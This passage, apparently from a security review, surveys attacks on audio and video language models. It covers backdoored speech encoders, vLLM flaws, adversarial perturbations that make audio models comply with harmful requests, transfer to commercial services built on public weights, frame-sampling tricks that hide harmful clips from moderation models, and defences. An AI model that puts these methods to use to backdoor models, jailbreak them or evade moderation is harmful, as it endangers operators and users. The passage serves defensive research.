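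They ran three sets of experiments. In one, they froze a single clean component and let the other two learn from the poisoned data. In another, only one component learned from the poisoned data while the other two stayed clean and frozen. The remaining set is closest to what happens when a developer downloads a compromised part: they took one component from a fully poisoned model, froze it and trained everything else on clean data. These are the main attack success rates, in percent:

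| Where the poison was | Speech recognition | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| All three components learned from poisoned data | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Only the encoder did | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| Only the language model did | 0 | 57.1 |
| Poisoned encoder reused, everything else trained on clean data | 0 | 63.5 |

Freezing one clean component hardly protected the model. For speech recognition, the attack still succeeded between 91% and 99% of the time, with the lowest rate when the frozen component was the encoder. A clean encoder therefore still encodes the click, and the connector and language model can together learn to act on it. When only the connector was trained on poisoned data, the success rate fell to 59%. Training only the language model on poisoned data did not implant the backdoor, apparently because a clean connector passes on too little of the click for the language model to use.

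Evidence from a different kind of trigger also suggests that the backdoor is in the encoder. Krčo and colleagues studied a backdoor that responds to one person's voice. They compared two poisoned versions of Whisper-medium on 16 recordings for which the first version produced the attacker's phrase and the second did not. When they copied a single late encoder layer from the first version into the second, the phrase appeared for 12 of the 16 recordings. Copying layers from the second into the first removed the phrase.

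### Why clean training removes some backdoors

The bottom row of the table matters most to developers because they usually freeze a pretrained encoder. Training the other parts on clean data completely removed the speech recognition backdoor, but the emotion recognition backdoor still worked more than half the time. Fortier and colleagues conclude that whether a backdoor survives depends on both the component and the task. The encoder has the most influence on the backdoor, and speech recognition is more resistant to it than emotion recognition.

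A likely reason is that the developer's clean data helps the attack on emotion recognition but not the one on transcription. To make the model report anger, a poisoned encoder only has to give any recording with a click the features of an angry voice. Training on the clean data then teaches the connector and language model to associate those features with anger, which completes the attack. A false transcript is a sequence of words, and nothing in the clean data teaches the model to write it when it receives the altered features.

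The size of the effect is uncertain. The first version of the paper reported 99.9% where the revised one reports 63.5%. In that version, a model with no backdoor mistakenly predicted the attacker's chosen emotion about 14% of the time. The rate was 19% with a reused poisoned connector and 17% with a reused set of poisoned LoRA matrices, so only the encoder clearly carried the backdoor over. The poisoned models' accuracy on clean emotional speech ranged from 46% to 71%, compared with 61% for an unpoisoned model. Fortier and colleagues attribute this range to natural variation, but a developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice a drop of 15 points.

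In the first version, they also tried to remove the emotion backdoor by unfreezing the encoder and retraining it on clean recordings. When they retrained only its last 15 layers on the original dataset, the attack still worked 95% of the time. Retraining the whole encoder reduced this to 19% and kept accuracy at 69%. Training on a different emotion dataset seemed to remove the backdoor whether they retrained 15 layers or the whole encoder. But the model then scored only 21% to 23% on the original recordings, so its failure to respond to the click there is weak evidence that the backdoor was gone. The results on the new dataset are more convincing, because the attack worked at most 14% of the time and accuracy was close to that of a model trained on that dataset from scratch.

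All of this concerns an attacker who poisoned the encoder for the task the developer later used it for. Someone who uploads an encoder for general use doesn't know what people will build with it.

### Backdoors for unknown tasks

Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, studied an attacker who downloads an acoustic foundation model, alters it, publishes the altered copy and waits for somebody to use it. Acoustic foundation models are base models for sound that developers adapt to many tasks. The study used the encoders HuBERT and WavLM.

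With no particular task in mind, the attacker cannot choose a false answer, so the attack destroys information instead. It trains the encoder on a combined loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{benign}} + \kappa\, D(\hat{o}, v),$$

where $\hat{o}$ stands for the features of a recording that contains the trigger, $v$ is a fixed vector, $D$ measures the distance between them and $\kappa$ sets the balance. The first term keeps the features useful on ordinary recordings. The second pushes the features of every triggered recording towards the same vector, regardless of who is speaking or what they say. A model built on top of the encoder then has almost nothing to work with.

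The trigger in most tests was a siren, quiet enough that a clean encoder coped with it. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned clean and backdoored copies of HuBERT for nine tasks, using clean data throughout. The results for five of them, in percent, were:

| Task and measure | Clean encoder, siren | Backdoored encoder, no siren | Backdoored encoder, siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (word error rate) | 14.4 | 11.4 | 98.4 |
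| Keyword spotting (accuracy) | 93.3 | 94.3 | 28.0 |
| Intent classification (accuracy) | 95.5 | 98.2 | 6.6 |
| Emotion recognition (accuracy) | 61.2 | 61.3 | 34.7 |
| Speaker identification (accuracy) | 79.1 | 76.9 | 0.7 |

Without the siren, the main visible drop in accuracy was in speaker identification, from 81.9% to 76.9%. Results were similar with WavLM, and when a dog's bark, a flute or an oboe replaced the siren.

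This result is compatible with the finding by Fortier and colleagues that clean training protected speech recognition. Their attack had to make the model produce a particular false output, which a model trained on clean data may not learn to do. This attack only has to prevent the correct output, and clean training cannot restore information that the encoder has discarded.

The damage is also more limited, because an attacker who plays the siren near a voice assistant makes it fail but cannot choose what it says or does. The risk is greater in systems that use a voice as a credential. In speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, the equal error rate (the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) rose from 5.5% to 31.3%. None of the nine tasks involved a large language model, so it is still unknown how one that processes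 audio would respond to such features.

The attack works when the trigger is played aloud in a room. Yun and colleagues played 204 speech samples through one loudspeaker and the siren through another, each a metre from a laptop's microphone. The backdoored encoder led to a word error rate of 83%, compared with 25% for a clean one in the same room. They also built a version that responds only to a beep followed by a bark. The error rate was 82% with the sounds in that order and 12.5%, close to normal, with the order reversed. A developer who tested a downloaded encoder against a library of everyday sounds would miss this kind of trigger.

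Common defences did little. Pruning removes the neurons that seem least necessary for clean speech, in the hope of removing the backdoor with them. With 60% pruned, the error rate under attack was still 37%, and the error rate on clean speech had doubled to 23%. Deleting parts of the input at random ruined recognition of clean speech long before it affected the attack. Retraining the entire encoder worked better, as it did for Fortier and colleagues. With at least 80 hours of labelled speech and about 13 times the usual training time, the error rate under attack fell below 20%. Yun and colleagues point out that few tasks other than speech recognition have that much labelled data, and that people reuse encoders to avoid needing that much data and training.

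### Looking for poison in a model's activations

Activation clustering is a standard way to find poisoned examples without knowing the trigger. The developer runs the training examples through the model, records the internal activations, and sorts them into two groups by similarity. If the model processes poisoned examples differently, their activations should form a separate group, usually the smaller one.

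This assumes that poison is the biggest difference among the examples. In a model that learns several tasks, the tasks themselves can differ more. Suppose half the examples belong to one task and half to another, with average activations a distance $d_t$ apart. Splitting the examples by task then accounts for $d_t^2/4$ of the variance in the activations. Splitting off a poisoned share $p$, at a distance $d_p$ from the rest, accounts for

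$$p(1-p)\,d_p^2 .$$

When 5% of the examples are poisoned ($p = 0.05$), splitting the activations into two groups separates poisoned from clean examples only if the poison moves the activations at least about 2.3 times as far as a change of task does. Otherwise the two groups correspond to the two tasks, and each contains poisoned examples. Fortier and colleagues found that splitting the activations shared by several tasks into two groups did not separate poisoned from clean recordings.

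Dividing the recordings into four groups did separate the poisoned ones from the clean ones, but the researchers already knew which they had poisoned. A developer does not know how many groups to use, and using more also splits clean data by accent, microphone or speaker, so any of those groups could look suspicious. Krčo and colleagues also knew whose voice to look for when they saw the target's recordings form a distinct cluster in Whisper's last encoder layer.

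A developer who downloads an encoder can't find a backdoor by clustering the poisoned recordings, because the attacker keeps them. Clustering the developer's own clean data doesn't show how the encoder reacts to a sound that the data doesn't contain.

### Code that comes with the weights

Attackers may only need to change the code distributed with a model, not its weights. Repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, often include Python code that must run to build the model. Running it gives the repository's owner control of the developer's machine, so loading programs normally require the developer to allow it through a setting called `trust_remote_code`.

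vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running large language models on servers, has ignored that setting more than once. From version 0.10.1 until 0.14.0 it ran code from a repository at start-up without checking for permission, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (a CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw). The attack needed no contact with the running server, because the code ran before it accepted its first request.

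In another case, two files in vLLM switched the permission on when loading parts of a model, even if the operator had explicitly refused it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* lists every version from 0.10.1 up to 0.18.0 as affected. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in its products, adds in *CVE-2026-4944* that the override mainly affected servers loading the models NemotronVL and KimiK25. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a similar flaw from 2025 in the configuration code for a Nemotron vision-language model. vLLM's shared code checked the permission, but code written for individual models bypassed the check.

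### Checking where a download came from

An operator can review one revision of a model and pin it, so that the software loads only that revision. This protects against a repository owner who later turns malicious or loses control of the account. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM applied the pin to only some files. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-47155*, vLLM could still fetch items including code, image processors and certain weights from the repository's default revision. Operators could therefore believe they were running a reviewed model when part of it came from another revision.

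Even a working pin or a matching checksum shows only that a file has not changed since it was published. The attacker whom Yun and colleagues describe publishes the backdoored encoder openly, so the victim receives the file as the attacker uploaded it. Comparing checksums with the original developer's release would expose a tampered copy that claims to be the original, but not a backdoor in a fine-tuned version, whose weights are supposed to differ, or one that the original developer planted. File formats that store only numbers stop a download from running code, but they do not exclude backdoors in the weights, because the weights are themselves numbers.

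A developer can therefore verify who published a file and whether it has changed, and can stop it from running code. These measures do not show whether the weights contain a backdoor, so the developer must either trust the publisher or retrain the model.

### Flaws in software that decodes sound and video

The software that unpacks a clip for the encoders often fetches it from a web address supplied by a stranger. vLLM's 2026 advisories include a flaw at this step. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, an attacker could take over a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. Red Hat rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, partly because the attacker needed no account and no action by a user.

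The attack combined two weaknesses. vLLM's error messages revealed where data sat in the server's memory, and the video decoder it uses from the open-source libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg could write past the end of its allotted memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* lists the affected versions as 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1, which contains the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) indicates that only servers running a video model could be attacked this way. The model's weights and safety training made no difference because the attacker gained control during decoding. The fix was incomplete, as a later advisory in GitLab's collection reports that some newer response routes still disclosed memory addresses.

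Other flaws let an attacker crash a server by making it decode too much data. vLLM decodes at most 32 frames per video by default, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34755* describes a way to submit frames that bypassed this limit, so one request could fill the server's memory. GitLab's collection includes a related flaw in the code that samples frames for Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, where adding 74 bytes to a request raised memory use from about 2.3 to 13.6 gigabytes. vLLM also had a ten-minute audio limit to stop small compressed files from expanding into gigabytes of sound, but it applied the limit to its transcription service and not to its chat service, which used the same decoder.

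The advisories describe fixes that repeatedly left open a second route to the same weakness. For example, vLLM's developers had restricted which web addresses and local files the server would open, but the code for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, opened them without applying those restrictions. Each new audio-video language model has its own code for preparing sound and pictures, and that code can bypass protections that work elsewhere.

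A quieter flaw changed what the model heard. Many audio models need a single channel, so software has to merge the channels of a stereo or surround recording. For $n$ channels $x_1,\dots,x_n$, vLLM relied on the audio library Librosa, which by default computes the plain average

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

The international broadcasting standard weights the channels differently to match what people hear. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34760* (2026) records the resulting mismatch in vLLM, which was present from version 0.5.5 until version 0.18.0 fixed it. Sound faint or inaudible to a listener could reach the model much louder, so a moderator could approve a recording by ear without hearing what the model would process. As of April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed no known exploitation of the flaw.

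## Small changes to sound or picture, and what open weights add

An attacker with no access to the training data, the weights or the decoding software can still alter the clip itself. An adversarial perturbation can consist only of computed noise, with no speech or visible object.

### How small changes add up

Let $s(x)$ be any number that the model computes from a recording $x$, such as one encoder feature or the score of the correct answer. For a small change $\delta$,

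$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient, the effect on the score of raising sample $i$ slightly. If the attacker may change each sample by at most $\epsilon$, the best choice is to move every sample by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score, for a total effect of $\epsilon\sum|g_i|$. Random noise of the same size raises the score about as often as it lowers it, so most of its effect cancels out, and the typical result is only $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$. If every sample matters equally, the computed change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective. For a ten-second clip with 160,000 samples, that is a factor of 400.

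In practice some samples matter far more than others, which reduces the advantage. The approximation also holds only close to the original recording, so attackers take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming any change that exceeds the bound. The altered recording shifts the encoder's features, which the language model processes like any others.

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, tested two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, on harmful requests spoken in synthetic voices. Neither model complied with any of the requests in the control tests, which used either the original audio or audio with random noise added. When the added noise was computed to make the model comply, the attack succeeded on 79% of the requests to Qwen2-Audio and 92% of those to LLaMA-Omni.

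Computing the gradient exactly requires the weights. An attacker without them can estimate the gradient from the model's answers to many queries, or develop the attack on a stand-in model and rely on it also working on the target.

### Which part of the model to attack

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, altered the soundtrack of videos but not the picture or the question. Their main target was VideoLLaMA2, an open model that processes sound, video and text. They computed one ten-second sound and added it to every clip, repeating it for longer clips. They aimed only to make the model's correct answers wrong.

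They compared six ways of computing that sound. One was to change the encoder's output as much as possible by minimising the cosine similarity

$$\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(x)\big) = \frac{E(x+\delta)\cdot E(x)}{\lVert E(x+\delta)\rVert\,\lVert E(x)\rVert} ,$$

where $E$ is the encoder followed by the connector, and a value of 1 means that the features still point in the same direction. This requires no question, no correct answer and no language model. Three other methods targeted attention, the weights that set how much the language model draws on each token. The remaining two targeted the language model's internal states and the probability of the correct answer.

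The table shows results on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes with sound. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. The last column compares the energy of the added sound with that of the original, and is calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios that Hussain and colleagues report.

| What the attack targeted | Attack success rate (%) | Energy of the added sound (original = 1) |
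|---|---|---|
| Encoder features | 89.1 | 1.5 |
| More attention to sound | 56.2 | 0.9 |
| Less attention to picture | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Random attention | 17.2 | 1.0 |
| Internal states | 15.1 | 0.9 |
| Final answer | 10.3 | 14 |
| All six together | 96.0 | 4.2 |

The combined attack cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, below what guessing would normally give on a multiple-choice test. The model's confidence was still 0.85 on the answers the attack made wrong, compared with 0.93 on clean clips, so an operator who watched for low-confidence answers would miss most of the errors.

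The sound behind the 96% figure carries about four times the energy of the original soundtrack, so a listener would surely hear it. Hussain and colleagues describe their best attacks as causing little perceptual distortion, but they base this on a measure designed for images, which they applied to spectrograms. Loudness alone does not explain the success. The attack on the final answer was much louder but far less effective, and the attack on visual attention was almost as loud as the encoder attack but changed only about a fifth as many answers.

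They conclude that the encoder is the critical weak point. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the success rate of the attack on the final answer ranged from 2% to 93% in other runs, which used different numbers of clips and optimisation steps. One run reached 64% with fewer clips and fewer steps than the run in the table. The encoder may therefore be easier to optimise against, but it may not be the only effective target.

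An earlier study of video, *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite order. The researchers describe their attack as the first adversarial attack on video language models. On Video-ChatGPT, targeting the language model's last internal state damaged the answers more than targeting the video features did, and targeting both damaged them most. Attacks on the video features were more likely to make the model produce gibberish, such as a long string of sixes.

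Video-ChatGPT answered 50% of questions about the ActivityNet videos correctly. In the control tests, it answered 45% correctly when random noise covered the frames and 30% when every frame was black. The attack reduced its accuracy to 20%, so altering the video harmed performance more than removing the picture entirely.

### Transfer to other models

Hussain and colleagues report that their attacks transfer poorly between architectures. However, they tested whether another model's answers changed using only the attack on the final answer, which had the lowest success rate of the six. When computed on VideoLLaMA2, this attack changed 10.3% of that model's correct answers, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-Omni's and 3.6% of Qwen3-Omni's. When computed on Qwen3-Omni, it changed 4.4% of that model's correct answers and 3.8% of Qwen2.5-Omni's. Because the attack rarely worked even on the model it was computed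 on, these results are weak evidence about how well stronger attacks would transfer.

The encoder attack was also tested across encoders, by measuring features rather than answers. The sound that reduced cosine similarity to 0.50 in VideoLLaMA2's encoder reduced it only to 0.75 and 0.70 in the two Qwen encoders. But an attack computed on Qwen3-Omni's own encoder reduced similarity there only to 0.93. The Qwen encoders may be harder to attack by this method, even when the attacker has their weights.

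One of their results looks more like successful transfer. The sound made to attack VideoLLaMA2's encoder raised the word error rate of Whisper, which has a different encoder, by 96 percentage points. They attribute the increase to the amount of distortion, but the attack on visual attention added nearly as much sound and raised Whisper's error rate by only 10 points.

Reports on whether video attacks transfer between models also conflict. Videos that Li and colleagues altered to fool Video-ChatGPT also cut the accuracy of another model, VideoChat, from 35% to 8%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, tested the same method between other pairs of models and saw almost no loss of accuracy. Their test was weaker than the original because they altered only 30% of the frames and optimised for far fewer steps.

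The I2V-MLLM attack is designed to transfer to video models without needing access to any of them. It runs on BLIP-2, an openly published model for still images. For each video, the attack alters selected frames so that BLIP-2's visual features move away from the originals and no longer match a written description of the scene. It then copies each change to the neighbouring frames, because the attacker doesn't know which ones the target will sample. This copying raised the average attack success rate from 33% to 58%.

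The results for four open video models on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short clips, were as follows, in percent:

| Target model | Accuracy on clean video | Accuracy on altered video | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9 | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0 | 29.3 | 45.5 |
| VideoChat | 60.2 | 26.1 | 63.1 |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8 | 17.1 | 74.9 |

On a second dataset, MSRVTT-QA, the average success rate was 60.8% in the detailed results but 58.3% in the abstract. Success depended heavily on how much the attack could change each pixel. At an eighth of the usual limit, the average on MSVD-QA dropped to 18%.

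Accuracy is the better measure here because the attack success rate counts only answers that go from right to wrong. When Huang and colleagues transferred the older method to Video-LLaMA, the attack success rate was about 21%, but accuracy changed by less than one point because almost as many answers improved as got worse. The low transfer rates for sound could also include such random changes.

In *CAVALRY-V*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models, including two commercial ones. They trained a generator, a network that takes in video frames and outputs the changes to make. It can alter a video several minutes long in seconds. They used gradients from a small open model, InternVL2.5-1B, to train the generator to disturb both that model's visual features and its answers. They also trained it to disturb the features of a separate image classifier, which they chose because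 its smoother responses should help the attack transfer to other models.

They measured the effect by the models' scores on MMBench-Video, a test of video understanding:

| Target model | Clean score | Score under attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.42 | 12% |
| QwenVL-2.5-7B | 1.45 | 1.25 | 14% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.59 | 8% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.45 | 8% |
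| Aria | 1.60 | 1.50 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.39 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.70 | 10% |

The 22.8% in the abstract is the attack's average advantage over the best rival attack, not the fall in the models' scores. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, the best rival lowered the score to 1.41, almost as low as this attack did. Both commercial models are now old, but the attack affected them about as much as the open ones. A larger model from the same family as the stand-in was affected no more than QwenVL or Gemini. Some of the damage evidently transfers to unrelated models, but it is modest. Questions that a model could answer from general knowledge were less affected. In one example, the model still explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly while misidentifying the make of a car.

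Differences in design could explain why the sound study reports poor transfer and the two video studies report success. Hussain and colleagues computed one sound on a single model, used it for every clip, and did not try to make it general. Even on VideoLLaMA2, the encoder attack's success depended on the type of video. A sound computed on music videos changed 89% of answers about music but only 2% of answers about everyday scenes. Both video attacks tailor the change to each video and were designed to transfer.

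Shared components may also help attacks transfer. Huang and colleagues tracked how features shifted in BLIP-2 and in each target model as the attack progressed. The correlation between these shifts was exactly 1 for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the two models most affected. This would be expected if both models reused BLIP-2's visual components, a possibility Huang and colleagues do not discuss. In that case, part of the reported transfer is an attack on the same weights in a different product. None of this shows that attacks through sound inherently transfer less well than attacks through video. A fair comparison would take the strongest sound attack, tailor it to each clip and measure answers on other models.

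### When a service inherits published weights

An attack computed on one model works on an unrelated model only if the two respond to the change in similar ways. When a commercial service runs a model whose weights are public, the attacker can compute the change on the target itself. Chen and colleagues showed this with AudioHijack, which they prepared on the published Phi-4 and Voxtral weights and used against Microsoft's and Mistral's commercial versions. Results were weaker on a larger Voxtral model that shared only the audio encoders with the one they had used.

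Studies often describe both cases as black-box transfer because the attacker cannot see inside the service, but they are very different for an operator. The drop of about a tenth on GPT-4.1 Mini is a reasonable guide to one attack on a model with no known relation to the stand-in, but not to attacks on a service built on a public model. An operator of such a service should assume white-box attacks. The same applies when a company trains its own language model but keeps a published encoder and connector frozen, because the most effective single attack on VideoLLaMA2 needed only those two parts, which remain public even if the rest of the model is secret.

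Supporters of open weights point out that defenders need access too. The repair that Djanibekov and colleagues propose is an example. They measured how strongly each neuron $i$ in a layer reacts to computed noise,

$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\big| ,$$

where $A_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ the length of the input. They then replaced the activations of the most sensitive neurons with those from a clean copy of the recording. A deployed system has no clean copy, so it would run the recording through a noise remover and use the result as an approximation. They report robustness of up to 99% without retraining and with negligible loss of usefulness, although Hussain and colleagues describe the same work as exposing a trade-off between the two.

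*SARSteer* (2025) also intervenes in a model's internal states, here to steer it towards refusing. On Kimi-Audio, it reduced the success rate of one kind of spoken jailbreak from 58% to 10%, and of another from 14% to 6%, with 50 attempts for each. If a company offered a model only through a paid service, nobody outside the company could develop or check either repair on it.

Public weights let people other than the company's chosen testers examine a model, and let customers install repairs without waiting for the supplier. However, a developer cannot recall published weights, a repair protects only the operators who install it, and an attacker can download the repaired version and compute a new attack. The added risk is clearest for services that run the published model or its components, and evidence from video suggests it is smaller for unrelated models. Defenders do benefit, but how much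 depends on whether the repairs still work once attackers know about them.

### Detecting and cleaning altered clips

Some defences inspect or clean the input without changing the model. WaveGuard, designed for speech recognisers, slightly distorts a recording, for example by filtering or resampling it, and checks whether the transcript changes. The idea is that mild distortion breaks an attack that relies on computed noise but leaves ordinary speech intelligible.

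An audio language model produces an answer instead of a transcript, so Chen and colleagues compared the model's word probabilities before and after the distortion. This detector's AUC was below 0.6 for every distortion. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random altered recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the distortions did not remove the noise they had added, which they had shaped to resemble room echo, and that word probabilities are an unstable signal.

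A detection method that hid some of the audio tokens from the model and checked whether the output changed worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. Its equal error rate was still between 21% and 36%. At that threshold, it would wrongly flag at least a fifth of ordinary recordings, which is too many for a service that processes thousands a day to reject.

Purification tries to remove the harmful change instead of detecting it. *De-AntiFake* (2025), a study of protection against voice cloning, divides audio purification methods into two groups. It describes simple transformations such as filtering, compression and smoothing as easy to use but ineffective. The second group rebuilds the recording with a trained model. The leading methods in this group use diffusion, in which the defender adds enough random noise to mask the change and a network then reconstructs clean speech.

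Diffusion-based purification achieved the best results at the time on recognising spoken commands, but *De-AntiFake* notes that most such methods were designed for speech or speaker recognition. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) also describes speech recognition as the main use so far, and proposes adjusting the strength of purification to each input. A network that rebuilds clean speech might also remove sounds that a user wants the model to describe, as might the speech filter that Lin and colleagues used against noise triggers.

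Even older systems need some defence. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tested four speaker verification systems. Their equal error rates were between 0.2% and 1.25% on genuine recordings and rose to about 80% in most cases under strong white-box attacks. The study rightly includes a separate test for attackers who adapt to the purifier, since an attacker who can run the purifier can optimise a change to survive it.

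The same standard applies to defences that work inside the model. The attacks that *SARSteer* calls adaptive are text jailbreaks converted to speech, so they are adapted to a new medium rather than to the defence. Activation patching depends on a noise remover that an attacker could also download and optimise against.

### Checking that sound and picture agree

Video can be used to check whether a speaker's lips match the words in the audio. Hussain and colleagues recommend defences that compare the two streams, but did not test any.

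Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, tried this on models that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements together. They used SyncNet, a network trained to tell whether a soundtrack is in time with a face. It compares features of the picture with features of the sound at a range of time offsets $k$, and its confidence is

$$c = \operatorname{median}_k d_k - \min_k d_k ,$$

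where $d_k$ is the distance between the two sets of features. In an untouched clip, one offset fits much better than the rest, so $c$ is high. Computed noise in the sound and picture blurs the match and lowers it.

The detector's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 and was lowest against the most dangerous attacks. When a crude one-step attack cut a word recogniser's accuracy to 38% or less, the AUC was 0.83 to 0.99. A better attack, which took many small steps, cut accuracy to almost zero with less distortion of the picture, and the AUC fell to between 0.77 and 0.90. On whole sentences, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.90.

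The attackers in these tests knew the recogniser's weights but did not try to fool SyncNet. SyncNet is also a neural network, so an attacker who knew about the check could compute a change that misled the recogniser while keeping $c$ high. Ma and colleagues tested only speech recognisers, not language models.

*Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) describes a newer check for a different kind of tampering, in which someone replaces the words in a clip. The check compares mouth movements with individual speech sounds. It was right 95.8% of the time on average across its main test scenarios, and 82.8% of the time on forgeries from a video generator absent from its training data. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change the audible words, so they still match the lips. SyncNet could respond to such an attack only because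 the noise disturbed SyncNet's features.

Lip checks also need a visible speaker, so they can't be used on a narrated slideshow, and they would flag a dubbed film that no one had tampered with. The everyday scenes in AVQA, where changes to the soundtrack did the most damage, would need a check on whether a sound such as a bark or a bell fits the picture. Sounds from outside the frame would often cause false alarms.

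## Attacks on how video models select and compress frames

A video model uses only a small part of a video to answer. It samples some of the frames, then merges or drops many of their visual tokens before combining the rest with the user's text. An attacker can therefore hide material from the model, but not from human viewers, by placing it where one of these steps will discard it. This often requires only ordinary video editing, rather than noise computed to change the model's answers.

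### Gaps between sampled frames

Many video models take a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, however long the video is. If a model takes $N$ frames from a video of $T$ seconds, the gap between them is $\Delta = T/N$. A clip of $L$ seconds, inserted at a random point, includes at least one sampled frame with probability

$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{L}{\Delta}\right) = \min\left(1, \frac{LN}{T}\right).$$

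When a model samples 16 frames from a 160-second video, the frames are about 10 seconds apart, so a four-second clip falls entirely between two of them 60% of the time. A clip longer than 10 seconds will appear in at least one frame, but it may appear in only one. In a 16-minute video, the gap grows to a minute, and the model misses the four-second clip 93% of the time.

### How often models missed visible content

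In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether video models report harmful content that any viewer would notice. They added clips of violence, crime or pornography to 200 ordinary videos. The clip either replaced four seconds of the video, played in a small corner window throughout, or covered every frame as a semi-transparent overlay. They then asked the model whether the video contained that kind of content and counted how often it answered no.

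The table shows this omission rate, in percent, averaged over five open models: LLaVA-Video-7B, two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video.

| Where the content appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| In four seconds of the video | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| In a corner window throughout | 98 | 87 | 76 |
| Across every frame, as an overlay | 93 | 82 | 93 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the omissions to three design flaws. The first is sparse sampling, but gaps between sampled frames cannot alone account for the results in the top row. Their example videos last about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, so 16 evenly spaced frames would include at least one from a four-second clip 40% to 68% of the time. Even the best model reported the clip in only about 7% of videos, so the models must often have sampled a frame of it and still answered no. ShareGPT4Video, which picks out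 key frames instead of spacing them evenly, missed the clip in 98% of videos.

The second flaw is the loss of detail within each frame. Some models average neighbouring visual tokens, for example reducing a 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7, which leaves a quarter of the tokens. A window covering 5% of the picture would fall on about ten tokens before averaging and two or three afterwards, each partly blended with its surroundings. When the researchers enlarged the corner window, LLaVA-Video's omission rate dropped below 20% only once the window filled a quarter of the frame.

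The third flaw is that the language model makes too little use of the visual features it receives. LLaVA-Video and its own encoder, SigLIP, were compared on the same harmless and harmful videos. Both did well on the harmless ones, but the full model recognised far fewer of the harmful ones than a test on the encoder's features alone. The encoder had evidently captured information that the language model did not use in its answers. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the test on the encoder only had to sort videos into two groups, while the full model had to answer a question in words.

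How visible the content was to people poorly predicted whether the models reported it. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B missed pornography 41% of the time when it appeared in the corner window, and every time when it covered the whole frame as an overlay. Making the overlay more opaque barely improved detection for three of the five models. Some of these failures may reflect a general tendency to answer no, which an omission rate cannot distinguish from failure to recognise the content.

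### What this means for automated moderation

A platform can send a video to a human moderator when a model flags it as harmful. If the model doesn't flag it, that is only weak evidence that the video is harmless, because the model may have processed none of the relevant frames or ignored the ones it did process. An uploader can exploit this without knowing which model the platform uses. A long, innocent compilation with one brief violent scene could also go undetected for the same reason.

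Correct detections can mislead moderators too. In one video lasting 1 minute 52 seconds, a theft took place at 51 seconds. The model correctly answered that the video contained a crime, but it described a woman in a hospital and placed the crime at 59 minutes, so a moderator who checked only the reported time would find nothing.

These tests did not involve a real platform, which might also use image classifiers, user reports or matching against known files. They covered only open models, most of them from 2024. Newer models such as Qwen3-VL can sample many more frames, up to 2,048 in its case, which removes most gaps in a short video. However, the researchers asked directly about the harmful content, and a model may be less likely to mention it when a user asks only for a summary.

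### Choosing frames by relevance

Prompt-guided sampling was meant to close the gaps without processing every frame. The software first collects a dense pool of candidate frames $V_M$, often one per second. A small image-text model then gives each frame $f_k$ a score $r(f_k, q)$ for its relevance to the question $q$, and the video model receives only the $N$ best:

$$S(V,N,q) = \underset{f_k \in V_M}{\mathrm{top}\text{-}N}\; r(f_k,q).$$

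Prompt-guided sampling scores frames by their relevance to the user's prompt, so violent frames should rank high when a moderator asks about violence. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, confirmed that this helps, then showed how an attacker can undo it. Despite the paper's title, their attack, PoisonVID, leaves training data unchanged. It adds a faint perturbation to the harmful clip so that the scoring model rates it irrelevant. This is possible because software computes the score from pixels the uploader can alter, whereas an uploader cannot change a fixed sampling schedule.

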